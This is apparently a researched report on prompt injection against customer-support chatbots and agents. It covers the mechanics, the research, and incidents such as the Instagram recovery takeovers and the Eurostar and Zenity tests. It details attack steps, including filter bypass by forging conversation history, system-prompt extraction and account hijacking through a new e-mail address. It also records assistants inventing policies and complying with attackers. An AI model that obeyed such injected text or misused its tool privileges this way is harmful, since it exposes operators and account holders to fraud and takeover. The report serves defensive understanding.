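# Prompt injection against customer-support assistants: extracting internal rules, falsifying answers and triggering account actions

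## How a support assistant works and why crafted text can redirect it

A support assistant is a chatbot or agent, built on a large language model, that a company uses to serve its customers. The company (the operator) writes the assistant's rules, connects it to internal documents and, increasingly, lets it take actions such as issuing refunds or changing account details. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. The source may be the customer, or a stranger who has left text where the assistant will later read it. The result can be a leaked internal rule, a false statement about a fee, or a payment the operator never meant to allow. The term dates from 2022, and the weakness has persisted through several generations of models because it comes from the way language models take in text.

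### One question through the assistant

A fictional telephone company charges 15 pounds for a late payment. An internal rule, which customers do not see, allows a goodwill refund of up to 30 pounds. The company's assistant has one tool that refunds money to an account and another that changes the e-mail address on an account. A customer opens the chat, asks why the bill includes a 15-pound charge, and asks the company to remove it.

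The company's software puts the customer's question into a longer text, called the context, and sends all of it to the model. The context begins with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Here, those would include the late fee, the goodwill rule and an order to keep that rule confidential. The conversation so far comes next, and the software resends it with every turn because the model keeps nothing between replies. Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents, the knowledge base, for passages that match the question and adds them to the context. For this customer, it might find the public page on late payment and a staff article on disputed bills.

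The context also gives each tool's name, a line or two on when to use it, and the values it needs, such as an account number and an amount. OpenAI's developer guide to function calling, which lists refunds for lost orders among its examples, explains that these descriptions go into the system message and count as input like any other text.

From all this the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to use. A tool call takes effect only when the application acts on it. In the loop the guide describes, the application offers the tools, receives the call, runs its own code with those values, and returns the result to the model, which then gives a final answer or makes another call. At the telephone company, the model would request a refund of 15 pounds to the customer's account, the billing software would move the money,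 and the confirmation would be added to the context as more text.

So the money moves only because ordinary software accepts the request, which it could also refuse. Crafted text can influence every value the model fills in, so it also matters which values those are. The guide advises developers to have code supply whatever the application already knows, such as an order number. It presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security. A customer who misleads the telephone company's assistant may be able to reach anybody's account if the model supplies the account number, but only their own if the software takes it from the login.

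Each piece of the context carries a message role, a label that identifies the source of the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles: system (OpenAI's own messages), developer (the company that builds the application), user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (whatever a program returns). OpenAI therefore labels an operator's system prompt "developer", while many other systems label it "system". The roles also set an order of authority. Developers outrank users, and tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking role grants it. In one of the document's examples, a user orders a car-sales chatbot to drop its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the correct response is a short refusal.

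That is the intended behaviour, but OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match it. The user role covers what end users type but is also a "catch-all" for other material meant for the model, so a customer's request and a document that the application has pasted in can arrive under the same label.

### Why there is no firm boundary between instructions and data

Web developers met a similar problem decades ago with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose the telephone company's website has a form for an account number, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command for the customer database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can make the database execute it, and may be able to read or alter every record. This attack is called SQL injection, and developers prevent it with parameterised queries. The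 program sends the command with a placeholder for the value and sends the value separately, so the database engine never interprets any part of the value as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous and particularly misleads security professionals with a background in web applications. A database engine handles commands and values separately, but a language model receives everything, including the role labels, as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from all those before it. An operator can add a sentence saying that the following passage is only data, but both the sentence and the passage are text that shifts the prediction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt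 injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI took much the same view, also in December 2025, writing that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Support assistants face a further difficulty because, unlike a database, they have to follow some of the instructions that users type. A customer who asks the telephone company to remove a fee is giving a legitimate instruction, and an assistant that treated everything customers typed only as data would be useless. For this text, the operator is therefore mainly trying to limit which instructions the assistant follows, rather than to separate instructions from data, and it has written those limits in the same ordinary prose that the customer uses.

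*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message was not enough. Better prompts and further training did not produce a model that was both reliable and still useful. A year later, *ASIDE* (2025) addressed one cause in the architecture. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* rotates the numbers for data, so that every token is marked as one or the other from the start. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. This is perhaps the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query, but it only reduces the confusion between instructions and data,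 whereas a parameterised query rules it out.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examine the mechanism most directly in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the label itself. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifier gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" never more than 20 percent. The models therefore represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output.

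This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied the framing around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command registered least as user text to 70 percent where it registered most. Some framings may work for other reasons, though the link held even among framings that claimed the same role. A bigger reservation is that the classifier work covers only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and that stealing a file through a browsing agent is quite different from disputing a phone bill with a support assistant.

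They also found that the later a passage appeared in the context, the less it registered as system text, and adding more system labels did not help. In a long system prompt, a refund limit on the last line may therefore carry less weight than the same limit at the top.

Model companies train their models to rank instructions by source, and few dispute that this reduces successful attacks. But Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist planted commands mostly because the commands resemble attacks from training, rather than because the models register the text as coming from a source such as a web page. Only resistance based on the source should carry over to attacks in new words.

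David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that has more privileges than its user and that the user induces to misuse them. The telephone company's customers cannot write to the billing system, but the assistant's software can, so a customer who talks the assistant into a 200-pound refund is using the assistant's privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The practical advice is therefore to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. If the telephone company's 30-pound limit exists only in the system prompt, the refund tool itself has no limit. The e-mail tool is probably a worse risk, because whoever controls the address on an account can often reset its password.

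### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

In direct injection, the person talking to the assistant sends the crafted text. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, reported the first systematic measurements, on OpenAI's GPT-3. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and attacked them with short, manually written commands. Up to 58.6 percent of attempts to make the model print a particular hostile sentence succeeded, compared with 70 percent when the sentence was harmless. The most effective wording for extracting the application's prompt worked in 23.6 percent of attempts. The strongest GPT-3 version was the easiest to hijack, while attacks on the smallest succeeded in only 13.8 percent of attempts.

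OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less vulnerable to bare commands as they have become more capable, and that attackers have responded by using con artists' methods. Its example is a 2025 e-mail that posed as routine follow-up on a staff restructuring and told the recipient's AI assistant that it was fully authorised to send off an employee's details. The e-mail worked half the time in testing.

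In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to talk to the assistant, but plants the crafted text in something it will read later, such as a product review, a support ticket or the reference line of a payment. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. The routes they listed include waiting for a search to retrieve a poisoned page, sending the text by e-mail, and tricking a user into pasting it. Text on a web page worked even when it was invisible to the human reader. They showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they succeeded. Later models resist simple planted commands well. In a test by Ye and colleagues, such commands succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded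 26 percent of the time. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning notes, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent.

Not everyone uses the term in this sense, which affects how to read vendors' claims. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, written for the general public, reserves it for attacks by a third party other than the user or the AI. By that definition, a customer who attacks the telephone company's assistant is not performing prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, written for developers, counts any untrusted text that tries to override instructions, including text from the customer.

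*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots on public websites, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves two parties, a user and the model's provider, and the user wants something that the provider forbids everywhere, such as instructions for a weapon. Prompt injection involves the provider, the operator and whoever supplies the untrusted text, and the request may be harmless in itself. For example, the telephone company objects to a 200-pound refund, but the model's provider does not.

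Ordinary lying is harder to distinguish from injection. If a customer falsely claims that an earlier refund never arrived, and the assistant accepts the claim and pays again within its rules, it has followed the operator's instructions on false facts, a mistake human staff also make. If the customer instead poses as a manager and says the 30-pound limit no longer applies, the lie is about who may give orders, and an assistant that complies has departed from its instructions, which makes this injection. Many real attempts combine the two. OpenAI now treats injection and social engineering as a single design problem, and compares an AI agent to a support worker who acts for an employer while outsiders try to mislead them.

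The model can also be wrong without any crafted text in its context. It might misquote the late fee as 5 pounds. The customer sees the same false sentence in either case, so a screenshot of the answer cannot establish an attack. An investigator needs the model's full context to determine whether there was one.

### What an attacker can want

| Aim | At the telephone company | Who bears the harm | What the attacker needs |
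|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The assistant reveals the goodwill rule or another customer's records | The operator, and customers if personal data gets out | A chat window, and a secret that is in the context or within reach of a search or tool |
| False statement | The assistant misquotes the late fee or recommends a fraudulent payment page | Customers who rely on it, and the operator if it has to honour the statement | A chat window to affect one's own conversation; a place to plant text to affect other people's |
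| Action | The assistant refunds 200 pounds or changes the e-mail address on a stranger's account | The operator for the refund, the account holder for the address | A tool that can do it, and software that executes the call without a check of its own |

OpenAI's 2026 article describes two things an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that only uses public pages to answer questions has many sources but few sinks. If it can also issue refunds, an attacker's chat message can cost the company money.

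Disclosure is often the mildest of the three aims, but it can help an attacker achieve the other two. A customer who learns of the goodwill rule knows to ask for exactly 30 pounds, and Perez and Ribeiro note that a leaked prompt helps an attacker design the next attempt. False statements do the most damage through indirect injection, where the victim is an honest customer with no reason to be suspicious. Greshake and colleagues expected the confident tone of these systems to make such manipulation more effective, especially when the answer is hard to check.

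Whether an account action goes through depends more on the software around the model than on what the model says. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that a newer OpenAI model resists direct injection better, but still advises that application code check every tool call against the logged-in user's rights. With that check, the telephone company's assistant could still request a new e-mail address for a stranger's account, but the account software would reject the request.

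## Incidents and rulings: hijacked accounts, false prices and wrong policies

Instagram's account-recovery system lacked a working check of this kind in the spring of 2026. For about six weeks, outsiders used an AI support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner, to reset the passwords on other people's accounts. Meta says this affected up to 20,225 people. US states require companies to report breaches of personal data, so this case has dates, a figure and an official explanation of the cause, all of which are missing from most stories about support-assistant failures.

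### How the Instagram takeovers worked

Meta had promoted its AI support partly as a security improvement. It announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook, and that its recovery systems had become better at recognising an owner's usual device and location. It released the assistant on both services in March 2026. Meta (2026) listed password resets among the assistant's functions on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. But the company had also begun to use the assistant for people who could not log in to either service, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. The same announcement described another Meta AI system that had prevented an account takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

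It is hard for a support assistant to safely serve people who cannot log in. The fictional telephone company's software could take the account number from the customer's login, but a recovery tool has no login to use and needs some other proof that the person asking owns the account.

The attackers published their method in a video on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) and a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) described the steps. The attacker first used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town. After requesting a password reset, the attacker opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new e-mail address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button for resetting the password appeared.

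The one-time code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address the attacker had just supplied. If the assistant had sent the code to the address already on file, the owner would have received it. The main remaining obstacle was the attacker's apparent location, which anyone can change with a rented VPN.

Some attackers may also have had to pass an identity check. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, a blog post that other outlets drew on, reports that when Meta asked for proof of identity, attackers used AI to turn the victim's public photographs into a selfie video. This is plausible because Meta accepts selfie videos as verification. But the post relies heavily on material from social media, and Meta's official account of the incident does not confirm the claim.

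The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, which had not posted since 2017, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the White House and Space Force accounts. According to Krebs on Security, they also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said she recovered her account in five to ten minutes. Other owners complained in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that they had no way to take the problem to a human being.

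### How long it lasted and whom it affected

Meta gave its own account in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. Meta wrote that it discovered the problem on 31 May, disabled the tool the same day and cancelled every reset link the tool had sent by the faulty route. It then required the account owners to pass a security check before they could get back in. The letter covers 37 users in Nebraska. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, and give 17 April as the date of the breach.

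Those dates give a period of 44 days, which may be too short. Users on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), which cites 404 Media. Sources also disagree about the end date. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* and The CyberSec Guru both date an emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered anything. The better-supported date is 31 May, because it comes from a signed letter to a state attorney general. The takeovers may not have stopped then, however. A Meta spokesman declared the issue resolved on 1 June, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attackers were still hijacking accounts a day later.

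Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It called the total an upper bound because some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts. This week in security broke the news of the filing in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, but gave the figure as a lower bound, "at least 20,225" people. Meta's figure also excludes users whose password the attackers reset but whose account they could not enter.

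Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, had protected anyone. The CyberSec Guru reported in its headline that the attackers had bypassed it, and The Decoder repeated this. The evidence that 2FA did protect accounts is much stronger. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. The hackers who released the video said that their method failed against accounts with a second factor, and they had little reason to play down their own work. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted such accounts with password resets but had not got into them.

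2FA blocked the takeover but not the password reset. An owner with 2FA could find the password changed, or a string of reset messages in the inbox, and reasonably conclude that 2FA had failed, even though the attacker could not log in. The figure of 20,225 doesn't help determine whether 2FA failed, because Meta defined the count to exclude users with 2FA.

Meta promised to repair the address check before it relaunched the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other services. According to the Maine listing, it notified users on 19 June and did not offer them identity-theft protection. Meta's undated page *Account recovery & support* advertises an assistant that can act on a user's behalf. Another undated Meta page lists password resets as "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram", similar to the company's wording in March. Neither page makes clear whether the Instagram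 recovery tool has returned. ClassActionU, a site that recruits plaintiffs, invited users to join a class action over the breach, which does not establish that a case was filed. It remains unclear whether any court or regulator has tested Meta's account of what went wrong.

### The dispute over the cause

According to Meta, the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate code path kept the system from comparing the address supplied by the requester with the one on the account. The system therefore sent a reset link to an unknown address that it should have rejected.

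Other explanations centre on the assistant. Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection. The Decoder calls it both a prompt injection and a textbook confused deputy, and SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* calls it a confused-deputy logic flaw. El Destape's *No fue el chatbot* ("It wasn't the chatbot") comes closer to Meta's view, arguing that the fault lay in what the system allowed the assistant to do. These explanations overlap a good deal but point to different repairs, and each repair can be judged by whether it alone would have stopped the attack.

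Meta's own repair works however the request is worded and however the model interprets it. If the software compares the two addresses and sends nothing when they differ, the attacker gets no link.

The attack would probably still have worked if Meta had made the model immune to prompt injection but left the bug in place. The message that 404 Media found in one of the videos is a short, polite request, with no attempt to cancel the assistant's rules, no hidden text and no claim to special authority. An owner who really had lost an old e-mail account might write much the same thing, so a filter that looks for attacks would have nothing to find. Meta could have put the same address check in the system prompt by telling the model never to accept a new address. This might well have stopped most of the attempts, but clever wording can defeat a check placed there.

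The attack counts as prompt injection only if it made the assistant break Meta's instructions, which Meta has not published. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers falsely claimed that they had been hacked or had lost access to their old address. If Meta had told the assistant to help people in that position link a new address, it followed its rules but acted on false information, as it would with a customer who lies about a missing refund. If Meta had told it to accept only addresses already on file, the same conversation was a very simple injection. The published videos show only the chat, which would look the same in either case.

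The confused-deputy explanation fits the known facts better. The stranger could not change account records but the assistant could, so the stranger used the assistant's privileges. The corresponding fix is for the software to act only on rights that the requester has proved. This would have stopped the attack, as would comparing addresses, but it can also accommodate owners who have permanently lost their e-mail account and need to add a new one. Rejecting every unknown address would shut them out along with the thief. The Decoder suggests requiring confirmation through the original address or a device the owner has already verified. Only the device would help people who have lost the mailbox.

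Meta's explanation and the confused-deputy explanation therefore describe the same missing check, but they differ on how much the AI contributed. An ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent the same links to the same strangers, which supports Meta. But Meta connected the assistant to this code and offered it to people who had no login. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that "the model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls". That seems a fairer description than Meta's, because it covers both the bug and the decision to let the assistant take these actions.

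The chat interface may also have made matters worse. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that criminals already trick human support staff into giving them access to accounts, and that AI bots are just as eager to help. But Meta advertised answers at any hour, typically in under five seconds. The upper bound is roughly 460 accounts a day, and a human team handling that many similar requests might have become suspicious sooner, though only Meta's logs could confirm that.

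Schneier's conclusion is harsher. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this application. His view of the models is close to David C's view that prompt injection may never go away. His argument is less convincing for account recovery, where a working address check would stop the attack however it was worded, than for actions that nobody thought to protect. The CyberSec Guru relays unconfirmed reports of further methods, including one in which attackers used hidden characters and careful wording to make Meta's chatbot change usernames. If the reports are accurate, they describe prompt injection in the full sense, and repairing the e-mail check would not stop these attacks.

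### The one-dollar Chevrolet

An assistant that can only produce text can still make a promise its operator never intended. In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told the ChatGPT-based sales chatbot to agree with everything the visitor said, then offered to buy a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot agreed. The car was worth $76,000, according to Fast Company. The dealership never handed over a car, so Reuters overstates what happened when it describes the attacker as having tricked the bot into "selling" the vehicle.

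This was nearly the simplest form of direct injection, used against an early generation of models. It closely resembles the car-sales example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and newer models resist such bare commands better. Operators still lose control of their assistants, however. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got round the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. In one exchange, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then gave a detailed list of places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Reddit users also claimed to have used it as a free general-purpose chatbot, which, if true, left Amazon paying for the computing.

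The visitor almost certainly could not have sued successfully for the Tahoe, because a buyer who knows that the seller does not mean the price has no genuine offer to accept. The low price itself is less important. Courts in common-law countries do not generally ask whether a price is fair, and a dollar can be enough to make a contract binding. They usually judge an offer by how a reasonable person in the other party's position would understand it, so a shop that misstates a price may have to honour it if the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake.

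In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller mistakenly priced hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece. An English court refused to enforce the sale because the buyer must have realised the error. Singapore's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). Six buyers had ordered more than 1,600 laser printers online at 66 Singapore dollars each, when the correct price was 3,854 dollars. The court found that the buyers knew about the mistake and held the contracts void.

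The visitor in Watsonville was in a weaker position than any of these buyers, who had taken advantage of somebody else's error. The visitor had written the terms and told the chatbot to agree to them, so it would be difficult to argue that the dealership had appeared to offer a car for a dollar.

A company would find it harder to get out of a smaller promise. Suppose a customer uses crafted text to make the telephone company's assistant state that the late fee is 5 pounds instead of 15, then insists on paying only that. Because a 5-pound fee is not absurd, the company would have to rely on the full chat record to show how the customer obtained the answer. A company without such a record might find it cheaper to give in.

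### Air Canada's wrong refund policy

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot gave a customer the wrong policy, though nobody had manipulated it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, a customer could travel at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and did not get the money, then took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

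Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told customers. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the information there, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link and read the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

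Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The visitor in Watsonville would also fail this test, because the visitor didn't believe what the chatbot said and lost no money.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care might not be liable. Fast Company therefore overstates the ruling when it says that a business is fully responsible for every statement on its website. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. It is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it some weeks before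 the public release of ChatGPT.

Even so, the reasoning extends fairly naturally to indirect injection. If a stranger plants text in a product review that makes the telephone company's assistant misquote a fee to an honest customer, that customer is in much the same position as Moffatt, having relied on the company's own website with no way of knowing about the review. The argument would probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care. That would be hard to show if the company had let its assistant read public reviews without any precaution, years after researchers described the danger.

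Support assistants have continued to invent policies without an attacker's help. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. A support bot told one of them that this was due to a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. Some customers had already cancelled by the time Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, publicly explained that no such policy existed and that the answer had come from an AI support bot.

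Courts do not always hold a company liable for what its chatbot produces. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a state court in Georgia ruled in May 2025 against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued because ChatGPT falsely stated that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the model makes mistakes, and to the disbelief of the journalist who received the statement. *Walters* was a defamation claim about a general-purpose chatbot, and defamation has its own rules. A disclaimer would probably count for less on an airline's support page, where the company has put the assistant so that customers will rely on its answers. But what the reader believed mattered in *Walters*, *Moffatt* and the incident of the one-dollar car.

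### Viral screenshots and the problem of frequency

Moffatt's screenshot of the chat was good evidence because Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", which companies seldom do when screenshots are posted on social media.

In March 2026 a viral post appeared to show Pepper, the customer-service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing code for a customer. A nearly identical story about McDonald's followed, with users joking that its assistant could replace a paid AI subscription. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, summarised the McDonald's story as trending news and reported that it had 1.6 million views.

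Both stories were probably false, though the evidence against them differs in quality. Sally Evans, who manages Chipotle's external communications, told the trade publication CIO that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI. If she is right about the technology, Pepper could not have written the code. The McDonald's denial comes only from an unnamed source, who told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the company believed the images were fraudulent. Fast Company also observed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, as one would expect if a single fake had been passed around. Companies do have an interest in denying such stories.

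People believe fakes like these because the weakness they show is real. Anyone who has heard of the one-dollar Tahoe has reason to believe that a burger chain's assistant might debug code, and a fake screenshot takes minutes to make with an image editor. A real screenshot can also mislead if the user has cropped out an earlier message telling the assistant what to answer. The Instagram videos were at first much the same kind of evidence. They became credible when the Obama White House account publicly displayed the attackers' images, and more so when Meta described the fault to state officials.

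Confirmed cases include strangers taking over Instagram accounts through a support tool and a traveller losing money because of a wrong answer. Public cases are a poor guide to how often such harm happens, because they are not a representative sample. The Tahoe story spread because it was funny. Moffatt became known because one customer persisted over a few hundred dollars and the tribunal publishes its decisions. Meta had to report its breach because the accounts contained personal data, but a company whose assistant pays out refunds it should have refused may have no duty to tell anyone, and may record the loss as goodwill. Failed attempts become public even less often, which is one reason to want results from invited testers, who can record their failures as well as their successes.

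An increase in reports from one year to the next would not prove that assistants had become easier to attack, either, because companies have been deploying more of them and giving them more to do. Even for Instagram, where the number of victims has an official upper limit, nobody outside Meta can calculate a rate, because the company has not disclosed how many people used the recovery tool during those 44 days or how many attempted takeovers failed.

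## Authorised tests of companies' assistants

Researchers who test an assistant openly can report exactly what they sent and what came back, which makes their reports better evidence than a screenshot. In the tests published in 2025 and 2026, operators gave permission in several ways. The online bank bunq worked with a security company, Blue41, which attacked its assistant and then helped check the repair. Other operators run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that meet published rules. The train company Eurostar had only a disclosure policy, a standing invitation to report flaws. Nobody had commissioned the test of its chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Some researchers found a weakness first and told the company afterwards. Zenity, another security company, attacked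 a copy it had built itself.

Nearly all published reports describe successful attacks. Bounty programmes pay researchers only for the flaws they find. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that De Ceukelaire's research earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, but not how many assistants withstood the attacks. Such tests can establish that a particular attack worked on a particular system, but they give almost no idea of how many other assistants have the same weakness.

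Most of the testers also sell security services, which gives them a motive to use alarming language. *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), by the testing firm cirosec, states that even security-conscious teams consistently underestimate the risks of connecting a model to company data. That may well be true, but cirosec sees only the companies that hire it. Fabricated findings are less of a concern, because an operator can deny a false report, and most of the operators here fixed the reported flaws instead.

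### Hidden rules and tool lists

Eurostar's chatbot answered general enquiries on the company's website. Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners examined it in 2025. Willing (2025), *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes his report at length. With every new message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation back to Eurostar's server, which applied its content filter only to the newest message. Donald could therefore forge earlier messages without the filter blocking them. He then used prompt injection to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt and the name of its model.

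Donald did not access other customers' data or try to. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports the company's statement that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. Donald was mainly concerned that a leaked prompt, which reveals how a chatbot decides what to say, would be more useful to an attacker if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or loyalty accounts.

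A developer who writes as mldangelo and works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models by attacking them, objects that most of this is not a vulnerability. In the developer's view, a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm, and someone who gets past a public help chatbot's filter can only steer a model that can't do anything. As for extracting prompts, Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their own consumer chatbots.

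The objection is sound for Eurostar's chatbot as it stood, but weaker for prompts in general. Anthropic and xAI know that the public will read theirs, while an operator that expects secrecy may have written down things it would never publish, such as the telephone company's goodwill rule. One customer who extracts that rule gains at most 30 pounds, but a post explaining it to every customer could be expensive for the company. The obvious remedy is to keep such rules out of the prompt and let the billing software apply them.

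Eurostar's handling of the report did the company more damage than the report itself. Pen Test Partners wrote on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no reply. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* reports that when the firm asked for confirmation that its reports had arrived, it was told that some people see this as blackmail. That is milder than the accusation in the headlines, but still a strange reply to a company that had followed the published procedure.

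Eurostar had moved its reporting process to an outside provider in the meantime and could find no record of the messages. It later acknowledged it had overlooked the first e-mail. The company says it dealt promptly with the issues. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing on 22 December, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue".

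Extracted instructions become more useful to an attacker when the assistant has tools. In 2025 Zenity built a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making such agents, and connected it to a test environment in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the researchers made the agent reveal private knowledge and its internal tools, act without human verification and share complete customer records. An attacker who has a tool's description does not have to guess which records the agent can fetch or which values a request must contain.

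The records came from the sandbox, so McKinsey lost no data. How far the result applies to McKinsey's real agent depends on the settings Zenity chose for the copy. Zenity describes its demonstration agent as misconfigured. Anonymous users could start it through a public chat without logging in, yet it had privileged permissions. An agent with those settings is unsafe even if its model resists most injections, because one successful injection exposes the whole database. McKinsey's real agent may have required a login or had far narrower access, which testing a replica cannot establish.

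Zenity also had a commercial interest. On 4 September 2025, it announced a product, developed with Microsoft, that checks the tool calls of Copilot Studio agents as they happen (Zenity, 2025).

Comments in a discussion of the Eurostar report on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suggest that some operators do make this mistake on live systems. One commenter reviewed a planned chatbot for an employer and found in under three minutes that it could look up every customer's past orders. Another described a delivery company's chatbot that gives names, addresses and photographs of people's houses to anybody who guesses a tracking number and claims the parcel. Neither fault would take much skill to exploit, but both commenters are anonymous and name no company, so their accounts are weak evidence.

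### Replies that a browser executes

A website's chat window displays replies using HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain program code as well as text. If the page inserts the model's reply without neutralising any code in it, the reader's browser runs that code as though the company had written it. Web developers call this cross-site scripting (XSS) and have known how to prevent it for decades, but it recurs when they treat a model's output as their own text, even though a customer or a stranger may have got the model to write it.

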